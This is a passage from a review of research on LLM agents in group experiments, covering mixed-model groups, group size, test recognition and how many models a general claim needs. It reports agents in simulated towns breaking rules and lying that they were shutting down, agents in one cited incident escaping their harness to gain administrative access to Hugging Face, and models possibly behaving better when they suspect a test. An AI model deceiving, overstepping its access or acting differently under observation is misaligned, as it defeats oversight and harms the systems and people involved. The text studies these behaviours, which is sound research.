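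Which measure matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a rule would help people cooperate needs the right direction of the effect, and usually its size too. A business that lets AI agents negotiate for it needs to know the level, and the choice of model is still crucial for that.

The two measures are partly dependent, because an extreme level can hide an effect. In one REFLEX experiment, readers vote on a comment that starts with a score of 0 or +1. The starting score made no difference in three quarters of the runs. In the run that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, all 12 readers voted for the comment in every condition, so a higher starting score could not produce more votes. In another experiment, agents used up a shared resource so quickly that it hardly mattered whether they could see how much each agent took.

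Even the direction of an effect can differ between studies. In REFLEX, the option to punish raised final contributions to a public good in 36 of 40 runs and never lowered them. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, which also had groups of four, the same option significantly lowered final contributions in four of nine models. The two studies used different models, prompts and participant profiles, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. Agreement among eight models in one design therefore doesn't show that LLM groups in general respond to punishment as people do.

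## Do results from groups of identical agents carry over to mixed groups and real deployments?

Most experiments on AI social behaviour use small groups of copies of one model. Deployed agents may interact in much larger groups, with other developers' models, and in situations that nobody designed as an experiment. Results from small groups of identical agents often don't hold under these conditions. A group that had succeeded in every run failed when researchers added one agent with a weaker model. A group of six can also settle on a different word from the one its members prefer individually.

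### One overfishing agent in a group of five

Curvo and colleagues also ran the GovSim fishery with two models in the same group. In single-model groups, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo agents had each kept the lake stocked for all 12 months, while GPT-4o-mini agents had emptied it in the first month.

| Group | Average months survived (of 12) | Share of runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 | all |
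| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | none |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | one third |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | none |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | none |

(Curvo and colleagues planned five runs per new experiment, but they describe only three for the three-to-two mix, lasting 3, 4 and 12 months. Those three give the average in the table.)

They conclude that strong models can persuade weaker ones to cooperate. In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent proposes a limit of 10 tons each, and a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons agrees. But the GPT-4-turbo groups failed despite having just as large a majority of strong agents.

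A simple calculation suggests why. If four agents catch 10 tons each and one catches 20, only 40 tons remain, and the lake recovers to 80 instead of 100. The sustainable catch is now 8 tons per agent. If all five then catch 10 tons each, the lake starts the third month with 60 tons and the fourth with 20, and then it collapses. The GPT-4-turbo groups lasted a similar time, 3.7 months, and 69 per cent of their catches exceeded the sustainable level. The GPT-4o-mini agent made only a fifth of the catches, so the GPT-4-turbo agents must have overfished too. The DeepSeek agents caught less until the lake recovered.

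The two strong models looked equally good when each was grouped only with copies of itself, because neither ever had to repair a damaged lake. The difference between them appeared only when a partner made a mistake.

### Whose convention wins?

Mixed groups also raise the question of which model's habits the others adopt. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Is the Influencer?* with a version of the naming game for 24 agents, eight from each of three models in one family. They filled each agent's memory with 20 copies of a meaningless label, using a different label for each model. In every interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory, dropping the oldest. The prompt didn't mention a reward or a goal of agreement.

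The study included 108 trials for each of seven model families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's label won least often. When a group contained only two models from a family, the stronger model's label won between 67 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the family.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly a model favours the majority in its memory. Suppose 12 of an agent's 20 remembered labels are the same. A model with a strength of zero would say that label 60 per cent of the time, and a model with a high strength would say it more often. If *x*ₖ is the share of label *k* in what the group says, and *w*ₖ is the strength of the model that introduced it, the share changes at the rate

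d*x*ₖ/dτ = *x*ₖ (*w*ₖ*x*ₖ − Σ *w*ₗ*x*ₗ²)

where the sum covers all the labels and one unit of τ is the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. The estimated strengths of three Gemma 4 models are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from largest to smallest. If each label starts with a third of the total, the largest model's label initially grows at a rate of 13 per cent per unit of time and the middle one's at 5 per cent, while the smallest one's shrinks at 18 per cent. Small differences in strength can therefore decide the outcome.

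The researchers estimated these strengths from the same trials, so their match with the order of the winners is not surprising. A stricter test would measure the strengths in isolated agents and then use them to predict the winner in a new mix.

The rule may also hold only within a model family. When Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B shared a group, they won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of trials, which the researchers regard as close to chance. The researchers did not test a strong model from one developer against a weak one from another, a combination businesses are likely to use.

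Models whose agents agree among themselves may not reach agreement in a mixed group. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), the Qwen and TinyLlama agents in groups of ten settled on one word, while the two Yi agents kept another. This happened with all three random seeds, even when any agent could meet any other, although Yi agents can agree among themselves. Mixing models can also help, at least with problem-solving. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), mixed teams of four or more agents beat the best single model on a logic test by up to 14 percentage points.

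### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared single-model and mixed groups in a much richer setting. In each simulated town, ten agents live together for 15 days. They can trade, write, vote on laws and attack each other, although the rules prohibit theft, arson and violence. Four towns each used a different model, and a fifth combined all four models. The table shows the percentage of each model's actions that broke those rules.

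| Model | Own town (%) | Mixed town (%) | Agents in mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 2 |

Akkil and colleagues infer that an agent's alignment depends partly on the agents around it. The best evidence is Grok's rate, which fell in the mixed town to about a tenth of its level in the Grok town. But all the agents in the Grok town died within four days, so this compares a brief, violent collapse with a different kind of society. The other changes are too small to interpret. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates from 0.6 to 7.8 per cent, a far wider range than the change in Gemini's average. Claude's increase comes from three offences by one agent.

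The results for deception were different. Some agents told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down, when records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases in the Claude town, more than in any other town, but no deception by the two Claude agents in the mixed town. They confirmed five cases of deception by the ten agents in the Gemini town and ten by the three Gemini agents in the mixed town. Gemini agents broke the rules slightly less often in the mixed town but deceived others more.

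All these figures come from one run per town. The researchers say they ran each town several times with similar overall outcomes, and they make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

### From three agents to ten thousand

The number of agents can matter even if they all use the same model. Flint and colleagues varied group size in the two-word naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (August 2026). They tested Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his".

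Running thousands of agents directly would be too expensive. But an agent that remembers five interactions can have only 1,365 different memories in this game, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups. In their checks, the simulations closely matched groups that called the model directly.

Interaction strengthened some individual preferences, created others where agents had started out neutral, and reversed a few. For instance, Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

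Group size affected which word the agents agreed on. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 chose "African" in 60, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of the simulations that reached agreement. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where the agents' slight tendency to favour one word after certain past interactions prevails. An experiment with a small group can therefore miss an effect that would be certain in a large one. With groups of ten and 20 runs, a team would detect the bias towards "African" only about half the time.

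The general pattern was the same in all four models, with larger groups choosing more predictably. Most other details depended on the model:

- **The preferred word.** Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.
- **The size at which the outcome became certain.** It ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".
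- **Whether the group agreed at all.** Large Llama groups often failed to agree on two of the pairs, while large groups of the other models always agreed.

We therefore can't extend a result from 24 agents to larger groups without knowing that model's threshold. Flint and colleagues simulated only single-model groups in which any agent could meet any other, and they propose studying mixed populations next.

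### A social network of agents

Chirper.ai is a social network where every user is an LLM agent, and few experiments approach the scale of its field data. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed seven million English posts by about 32,000 agents, from April 2023 to May 2024. Most agents had a "backstory", a prompt that gave them a personality, and each chose whether to post, reply or follow others.

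The agents tended to follow others whose posts resembled their own, and connected agents became about six times as similar over a year. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence. About 31 per cent of the agents published at least one post that an automated tool rated as toxic.

Whether agents look more divided on Chirper.ai than in earlier experiments depends on the measure. Political assortativity, the tendency of the like-minded to be connected, was lower on Chirper.ai (0.13) than in networks that LLMs had generated without interacting (0.21) or among people (0.58). On a separate measure of polarisation, Chirper.ai scored highest, at 0.78, against 0.52 for the generated networks and 0.33 to 0.42 for people.

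Hashemi and Macy describe the platform and its prompts in detail but do not say which models ran the accounts, so the data cannot be used to draw conclusions about any particular model or to tell whether the agents formed a mixed population. Not knowing the models also makes changes over time hard to explain. The agents' posts became easier to identify as machine-written, which Hashemi and Macy attribute to agents reinforcing each other's style, but a switch to a new model could have had the same effect. Such a switch might also have made connected agents more alike, so a comparison with unconnected agents over the same months would be useful. Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive rather than causal.

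Incidents outside designed experiments also provide evidence. Minegishi and colleagues cite one from 2026 in which OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their harness and gained administrative access to the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, coordinating with each other along the way. A single incident doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs, so it can't be compared with rates measured in experiments.

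### When models recognise the experiment

Results may also fail to carry over because a model recognises that it is in an experiment and acts differently. In the September 2026 version of their audit, Zhou and colleagues gave six recent models the instructions from 576 published simulations and asked them to identify each simulation's purpose. On average, the models did so in 65.2 per cent of cases.

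| Model | All simulations (%) | Cooperation and trust games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.2 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.6 | 87.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.4 | 70.8 |

Whether a model recognised an experiment depended much more on the type of experiment than on the model. Models recognised 95 per cent of bargaining experiments and 91 per cent of those on public goods and shared resources, but only 25 per cent of open-ended agent societies. So many of the best-known results on AI cooperation come from the games that models recognise most easily.

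In a pilot with 39 papers and older models such as GPT-4o, the average had been 50.8 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the set of studies changed along with the models. Giving the old and new models the same prompts would show whether the problem is worse in the newer ones.

As with the naming game, it is unclear whether models use this knowledge while playing. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that it can matter when they tested friendships and enmities among three agents. Giving the agents varied personalities reduced the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points, and disguising the theory behind the experiment brought the reduction to 26 points. They attribute all 26 points to recognition, but that is the effect of the whole redesign. If they added the changes one after another, disguising the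 theory accounts for only about 12 points. The disguise also gave the agents less precise information about their relationships, which could have had a separate effect.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without recognising the particular experiment, and this may be a more serious problem than recognition for predicting behaviour in deployment. Some recent models write during evaluations that they may be in a test. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look more cooperative in an experiment than when deployed in a business. If some models suspect tests more often than others, that difference may partly explain how they rank on cooperation.

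### Models that outsiders cannot test

The UK government's AI Security Institute can test some models before their release, but most researchers can't. The leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they sell, and published studies don't include them. Cost and method further limit which models researchers test. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models because a 15-day simulation with flagship models would have been too expensive, and Flint and colleagues needed models whose answer probabilities they could access.

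Leaving out unreleased models does little harm to claims about the agents that businesses use today. The omission matters much more for claims about the most capable AI systems or next year's products. In the mixed naming games, the strongest model usually set the convention for everyone else. If that holds for models beyond those tested, an unreleased model working with weaker agents could have more influence on the group than any model in the published studies.

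## How many models does a general claim need, and which ones?

A team usually needs at least ten models from different developers to estimate how the average model behaves, and it may need more than 50 if the models behave very differently. Running the same three or four models more often can't make up for testing too few. One model is enough for some narrower claims, such as that a behaviour is possible.

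### The fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in his own field and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains it with a thought experiment. Suppose people type nouns and verbs equally fast. One researcher picks a few nouns and verbs, tests many people and finds that they type the nouns significantly faster. Another researcher picks different words and finds the opposite. Anyone who repeats either experiment with the same words will probably get the same result, but both researchers are wrong about nouns and verbs in general because they generalised from a few words to the whole language.

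Statisticians call a factor fixed if a study's conclusions concern only the values tested, and random if those values stand for a larger set. Clark argued that words are usually a random factor and that treating them as fixed is a mistake. A study that tests three models and draws a conclusion about LLM agents in general makes the same mistake with models.

Ball and colleagues showed that the usual margin of error can be misleading. They asked GPT-4 how often "mango" appeared in a list of 20 items, each either "mango" or "peach". It was right 48 per cent of the time when the question came before the list and 76 per cent when it came after. With the question first but the fruits replaced by "airedale" and "aspidistra", it was right only 30 per cent of the time. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the standard formula gives a margin of about four points. That is only a lower bound, because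 the formula accounts for the random choice of lists but not for the choice of question wording or list items. A margin calculated from many runs of one LLM is also a lower bound, because it leaves out differences between LLMs.

### An equation with a term for each source of variation

The standard remedy is a mixed-effects model, usually shortened to mixed model. (Here "model" means a statistical equation.) A simple version for an experiment with a treatment, such as giving agents the option to punish, is

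*y* = μ + β*T* + *a*ₘ + *b*ₘ*T* + ε

The outcome *y* is the result of one run, for example its cooperation rate. *T* is 1 in runs with the treatment and 0 in runs without it. The other terms are:

- **μ** is the average level without the treatment, across all LLMs in the target population.
- **β** is the average effect of the treatment, which is what a general claim is about.
- ***a*ₘ** is how far LLM *m*'s own level lies above or below the average.
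- ***b*ₘ** is how far its own response to the treatment differs from the average response.
- **ε** is noise, the variation between runs of the same LLM under the same conditions.

Suppose μ is 40 per cent and the treatment adds 20 points on average. An LLM with *a*ₘ = 30 and *b*ₘ = −15 would go from 70 to 75 per cent, apart from noise.

If a team tests *M* LLMs with *R* runs each per condition, the standard error of its estimate of β is

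√(σ_b²/*M* + 2σ²/(*MR*))

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the LLMs' responses and σ is that of the noise. Each LLM's own level drops out, because the team compares every LLM with itself. More runs shrink only the second term. The table assumes that σ_b is 15 points and σ is 20.

| LLMs | Runs per LLM and condition | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 80 | 8.7 |
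| 4 | 100 | 800 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 5.1 |

Running the same four LLMs a hundred times as often reduces the error by only 14 per cent, while spreading the original 80 runs over 40 LLMs reduces it by 42 per cent. However, spreading the runs this way leaves each LLM with one run per condition, which is too few to learn much about any single LLM.

### Three models and a margin of 92 points

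In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 per cent and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. The average is 43 per cent. If these three were a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the average model would be

mean ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the three rates (36.9 points) and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the sample gets smaller. For three models *t* is 4.30, so the margin is 92 points either way. The interval runs from −48 to 135 per cent, which includes every possible cooperation rate, so the three results tell us nothing about the average model.

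Affonso picked these three figures to illustrate how far apart models can be, not for that purpose. They include the highest and lowest of his 25, so their spread is larger than that of a typical sample. Across all 25 models, the standard deviation is about half the average rate, or roughly 20 points if the average is 40 per cent. Even with that spread, testing three models would leave a margin of error of about 50 points.

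The same calculation works for treatment effects. When Ye and colleagues rewrote a persona as a bullet list, cooperation fell by 75, 78, 36 and 1 points in their four models. The average drop is 47 points, with a margin of 58, so the four results don't establish that the format would affect the average model, although the effect on GPT-5.2 is beyond doubt. If the other three models were about as noisy as GPT-5.2, even unlimited runs of these four would narrow the margin only to 57 points.

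The number of models a team needs depends on how much the models differ. With three models, the margin of error is about 2.5 times the standard deviation between them. It falls to 1.2 times with five models, 0.7 with ten and 0.4 with 25. To estimate an average to within ten points, a team needs seven models if the standard deviation is 10 points, 18 if it is 20, and more than 50 if it is 36, as in the persona experiment.

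### When none of four models does it

Some claims concern how common a behaviour is. Suppose a team tests four models for price-fixing and none of them does it. If a share *p* of all models would fix prices, the chance that four independently drawn models all refrain is (1 − *p*)⁴. The largest share that still gives this outcome a 5 per cent chance is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.53

Up to 53 per cent of models could fix prices even though none of the four tested did. If none of ten models did, the upper limit would be 26 per cent, and with 25 models it would be 11 per cent. A team would need to test 59 models and find no cases to conclude that fewer than 5 per cent behave this way.

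The same calculation can show how broad a claim existing results support. All eight models in the REFLEX benchmark of group experiments predicted human effects better than they acted them out. If the eight were independent draws, we could be 95 per cent confident that at least 69 per cent of models share this weakness. This is enough to support a claim about most models, but not about all of them.

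These limits assume that the test always detects the behaviour in a model that has it. They also assume that the models are independent, which is often doubtful because many samples include several models from one developer.

### Twenty-five models that count as eleven

Two models from one developer usually share training data and methods, so the second adds less information than a model from elsewhere would. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people per household. Their solution is to calculate an effective sample size:

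effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* is the average number per developer, and ρ is the correlation between models from the same developer. If ρ is 0, every model counts in full, and if ρ is 1, all of a developer's models behave identically and together count as one.

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers, an average of 3.57 per developer. If the correlation between results from the same developer's models (ρ) is 0.5, the effective number of independent models is 25/(1 + 2.57 × 0.5), or about 11.

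Even 11 is too high for this sample, because the formula assumes groups of equal size. OpenAI contributed eight models, Anthropic and Google six each, DeepSeek two, and Meta, Mistral and Alibaba one each. The three large groups dominate a plain average over all the models, which reduces the effective number of models to about 7. Averaging within each developer first, and then across the seven developers, raises it to about 9.

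If the average cooperation rate is 40 per cent, its margin of error would be about 9 percentage points with 25 independent models, 14 with the equivalent of 11, and 18 with the equivalent of 7. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true value may vary by developer, since Anthropic's frontier models cooperated at similar rates to one another and OpenAI's models did not.

### How much of the variation comes from the model?

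Researchers can estimate the spread between models instead of assuming it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, July 2026) did so with six models. For each pair of words, a model had to either copy the second word or invent it, and afterwards identify which it had done. Model identity accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in whether a model copied a word correctly, 49 per cent in whether it identified the right source, and 4 per cent in how closely related it rated the two words. Six models could therefore be ample for a general claim about one outcome and far too few for a claim about another.

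Ranjan and colleagues call these shares indicative rather than precise and restrict their conclusions to the six models they tested. That caution is justified, because even with a random sample of six models, a share of 36 per cent would have an interval of roughly 18 to 77 per cent. Their six were also less varied than a random sample, since they came from two families and included two pairs of models that differed only in whether Google had trained them to run at lower numerical precision.

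Their analysis also shows why the choice of terms in the equation matters. As a check, they treated the models as a random factor and confirmed that splitting the task over several messages reduced copying errors (*p* < 0.001). But this equation included only *a*ₘ, which gives each model its own error level, and left out *b*ₘ, which gives each model its own response to the split. The responses did differ, with errors falling from 63 to 10 per cent in one Gemma model and rising from 0 to 15 per cent in another. Five of the six models improved, which gives *p* = 0.22 if each model counts as one observation. The benefit is real for several of these models, but the evidence that it would extend to others is much weaker than the first *p*-value suggests.

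*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) divides the variation in twelve models' results among four sources. The models listed uses for a plastic bottle in response to ten prompts, 100 times per prompt.

| Source of variation | Originality of ideas (%) | Number of ideas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41 | 51 |
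| Prompt | 36 | 4 |
| Model's own response to the prompt | 12 | 11 |
| Noise between repetitions | 11 | 34 |

Haase and colleagues give the first figure a confidence interval of 40.3 to 41.6 per cent. They calculated it by resampling the answers of the same twelve models, so it shows only how the figure would vary if they repeated the experiment on those twelve. If the twelve are treated as a sample from a larger population of models, the interval widens to roughly 26 to 67 per cent. The narrower interval is an example of the fixed-effect fallacy, which Haase and colleagues themselves warn readers about.

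Models' rankings can also change from one test to the next. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in many languages. On tests of understanding, a model's overall performance explained 67 per cent of the variation. On reasoning tests, the largest share (46 per cent) came from models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. An average over several tasks can hide these differences.

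A claim based on many models can still be weak if it rests on few questions. GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on 100 school mathematics problems and on new versions with changed names and numbers. Accuracy fell on the new versions, and the paper concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models, treating the problems as a random factor, and found a significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and adjusting for that removed the effect in about half of the eight.

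Długosz and colleagues rightly warn against blanket claims about LLM reasoning, but their result doesn't show that the other twelve models were unaffected. With 100 problems, a moderate drop in one model can easily fall short of statistical significance. If no model were affected, only about one in 20 should have reached significance by chance. They also analysed each model separately, so they did not estimate the average effect across models, which is what the original claim was about.

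### Eight agents, one run

The effective-number formula also applies to agents within a run. In the naming game, all 24 agents usually end up using the same name, so ρ is 1 and the 24 agents count as 24/(1 + 23), or one observation. Forty runs therefore provide 40 observations rather than 960.

The agents' dependence is less obvious when they only talk to each other. In November 2026, Zheng, Luo and Luu studied this in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, using groups of eight copies of a Qwen model. The agents had to divide a budget, and each had one of two private briefs that favoured different priorities. Some groups talked for 30 rounds and others did not talk. Before and afterwards, every agent completed a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget.

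The answers changed more in the groups that talked, by about 0.18 points per personality trait in each of two budget scenarios. Zheng, Luo and Luu conclude that each interacting group is a single observation, however many agents it contains. When they compared eight whole groups that talked with five that did not, the difference was still significant (*p* = 0.0008 and 0.004).

The conclusion is sound, though this change is not the best evidence for it. If talking changed every agent by a similar amount but independently, the agents would still be separate observations. Better evidence would be that agents in the same group resemble each other more than agents in different groups do. The researchers also estimated this correlation, which ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At the upper end, eight agents provide about as much information as 4.2 independent ones, while at the lower end there is no sign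 of dependence. A team can't know in advance which case it will face, so counting runs is the safe choice.

Talking to partners may not have been the main cause. Agents that wrote a similar amount alone showed about three quarters of the change, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

Counting groups accounts for chance differences between runs of one model, but a claim about LLMs also needs several models. Zheng, Luo and Luu repeated the comparison on five more models, and the average change was larger after talking in all five. Including the original Qwen model, that is six out of six (*p* = 0.03), which is reasonable evidence for the direction of the effect in models like these.

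### Choosing by developer or by training recipe

Affonso found that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does, which suggests choosing one model from each of eight developers if a team can test only eight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* that this can miss important differences. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to continue text, when developers teach it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason. The recipe is the combination of methods and data they use.

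The researchers tested four models that started from Llama-3.1-8B but had different post-training. One model replied to a forum post and another replied to that reply. A program checked whether the last paragraph of the second reply contained a hedging phrase such as "perhaps" or "might". The table shows the percentage of second replies that did.

| First reply written by | Meta's version | Tülu-DPO | Tülu-RLVR | R1-Distill |
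|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's version | 40 | 28 | 29 | 20 |
| Tülu-DPO | 34 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Tülu-RLVR | 35 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| R1-Distill | 40 | 20 | 22 | 34 |

(The columns are the models that wrote the second reply.)

R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, hedged in 34 per cent of replies to a copy of itself and in 16 per cent of replies to a Tülu model. This 18-point gap is larger than any corresponding gap Zhang and colleagues found between four similar-sized models from different families.

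The finding depends heavily on R1-Distill. The researchers also compared three-model panels by how differently the models used phrases for hedging, challenging and correcting. A panel of Meta's version, Tülu-DPO and R1-Distill scored 0.251 for diversity, while a mixed-family panel of Llama, Qwen and Gemma scored 0.034. When Tülu-RLVR replaced R1-Distill, the first panel's score fell to 0.005, well below the mixed-family panel's. These scores are rough, because the program's counts of challenges and corrections hardly agreed with an LLM's judgement of the same replies.

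The results are easier to reconcile with Affonso's than the title suggests. The four recipes came from three organisations, since the Allen Institute for AI made both Tülu models. Those two never differed by more than two points when they replied to the same partner, while models from different organisations differed by up to 20. So the largest differences were between developers, if "developer" means whoever did the post-training. In Affonso's sample, the company that did the post-training had generally trained the rest of the model too, so he couldn't separate the effects of the two stages. Zhang and colleagues held the starting model constant and still found large differences, which supports his suggestion that post-training shapes how models treat others. But they measured hedging in forum replies, and nobody has run the same comparison for cooperation.

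A model's developer is also a better guide to its behaviour for some companies than for others. Affonso compared the words that models used to explain their choices. Anthropic's models resembled each other closely, but each OpenAI model was closer to another developer's models than to the rest of OpenAI's. On average, models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same one. Without Anthropic, the ratio was 1.0, so models from the same developer were on average no more alike than models from different ones.

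A team making a claim about the average model should therefore first cover as many developers as possible. If ρ is 0.5, eight models from eight developers count as eight independent models, while two models from each of four developers count as 5.3. If the team has money left over, it should add models that differ in training, such as a reasoning and a non-reasoning version from each of several developers. It should also record which model each one was built from, because a model can be related to more than one developer's models. R1-Distill, for example, shares its origins with Llama and its later training with DeepSeek.

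### Do all models think alike?

Models from different developers are not fully independent either, since developers train on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's outputs. For *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages to 23 open-weight models and compared the answers with those that people had written. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, similarity averaged 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than the people's. The eight exceptions all involved one of two very small models that often wrote gibberish in languages other than English.

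The researchers also found the similarity within a model when they used several other measures, but they used only one measure for the similarity between models. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the comparison.

Similar writing doesn't imply similar decisions, as the wide range of cooperation rates shows. Where models do behave alike, testing a few is enough for a claim about today's models, but it may not be enough for a claim about LLMs in general, including future ones. If all current models share a habit because they learned from the same text, testing 25 of them provides only one independent example of how that text affects a model. Models trained on different material might not share the habit, and no statistical test on current models can rule that out.

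### Nobody draws models at random

One could object that these calculations are irrelevant, because a mixed model assumes a random sample and released models are not a random sample of any population. Companies choose which models to release, and researchers test the ones they can afford.

The objection is correct, but it makes general claims harder to support. An interval that treats the tested models as a random sample assumes favourable conditions. If that interval is already too wide, as with the three cooperation rates, the general claim is unsupported before considering how the models were chosen. If it is narrow, the claim holds for models chosen in a similar way, but extending it to other models requires further reasons.

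Sometimes a team can test every model its claim covers instead of a sample. If it wants to know how the agents that businesses use today behave, it can test all of the most widely used models and weight the results by use. The models are then a fixed factor, and more runs are enough to reduce the remaining uncertainty. But the conclusion stops applying when businesses switch to other models.

A team can also test a general claim by prediction. It can leave out one developer, predict its models' behaviour from the others and measure the errors, or it can publish a forecast for the next release. Predicting one new model is much harder than estimating an average, because the new model will differ from that average. The margin is *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*), which never falls below about twice the standard deviation between models. If the average in Affonso's sample is 40 per cent, a prediction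 of a 26th model's cooperation rate from his 25 would have a margin of about 44 points either way. A business choosing an agent therefore learns almost nothing from the average of 25 other models and has to test the one it intends to use.

### When one model is enough

A business whose question concerns only one model needs to test only that model. One model is also enough to show that a behaviour is possible, provided the team does enough runs to rule out chance and keeps records that rule out a fault in the harness. The team also has to report how many models it tried, because if it tests 20 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it should expect one positive result on average even if none of them has the behaviour.

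A single counterexample can refute a universal claim. For example, a 14-billion-parameter model refuted the claim that only the largest models can manage GovSim's fishery. But one exception hardly affects a claim about most models. If more than half of all models did X, the chance that five models drawn independently would all be exceptions is below 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Rejecting "most models do X" at the usual 5 per cent significance level therefore requires testing at least five models and finding that all are exceptions. It requires more if some of the five come from the same developer, since they may not be independent.

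## What should a study report?

A study should test whether its result holds for other models, limit its claim to what it tested, and give enough detail for others to repeat it. Researchers have proposed several reporting standards, most of which focus on that detail. A team that follows them will identify exactly which model it used, but may still draw a conclusion about LLM agents in general from that one model.

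### A complete report about one model

GUIDE-LLM is a checklist for behavioural and social scientists who use LLMs. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced it in 2026 in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts judges a list of proposals over several rounds. In the first round, 68 experts rated and commented on 29 candidate items, which the organisers reduced to 22 by cutting and merging. In the second round, 80 experts voted on whether to include each item. The 14 items that won more than two thirds of the votes became the core checklist, and the other eight became optional.

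| Item | Votes to include (%) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of access | 100 | core |
| Exact prompts | 98.8 | core |
| Settings, such as temperature and number of runs | 93.8 | core |
| Whether the team shares its code | 85.0 | core |
| Conversation transcripts | 66.2 | optional |
| Reasons for choosing the model | 53.8 | optional |
| Comparison with other models or methods | 48.8 | optional |

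Transcripts fell one vote short of the threshold. They are especially valuable in multi-agent experiments because they show whether the model chose a move or the harness filled one in.

Only 39 of the 80 experts wanted comparison with other models to be a core item. Feuerriegel and colleagues did not collect reasons for the votes, but several experts told them informally that they had voted against items they considered useful only for some kinds of study. That is sensible for a checklist this broad, since a team that uses an LLM to label interview transcripts, for example, usually makes no claim about LLMs in general. But teams that study how LLM agents treat each other often do make such claims, so the comparison should be compulsory in this field.

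Even the optional item doesn't require a second model. In the *GUIDE-LLM* template, a team describes any comparison it made, or ticks "No" if it made none. A hypothetical paper titled "LLM agents cooperate" could therefore test one snapshot, report its version, access date, settings and prompts, and complete all 14 core items. Readers would know which model the team had tested and how, but not whether any other model would behave the same way.

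The template also encourages, but does not require, teams that tried several models to name them and explain which one they used. If a team tried five models and wrote up only the one that cooperated, a reader might never learn about the other four. Feuerriegel and colleagues intend the checklist to make research transparent without prescribing methods, but a transparent report should state how many models the team tried.

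### Recording how the harness uses the model

Downes and colleagues proposed a much more detailed standard, ODD+LLM, in the paper that also rebuilt the naming game. It extends ODD, an established format for describing simulations whose agents follow written rules, by adding five blocks of documentation for LLM agents:

- the agent's design, including what it remembers, which actions it can take and whom it can talk to
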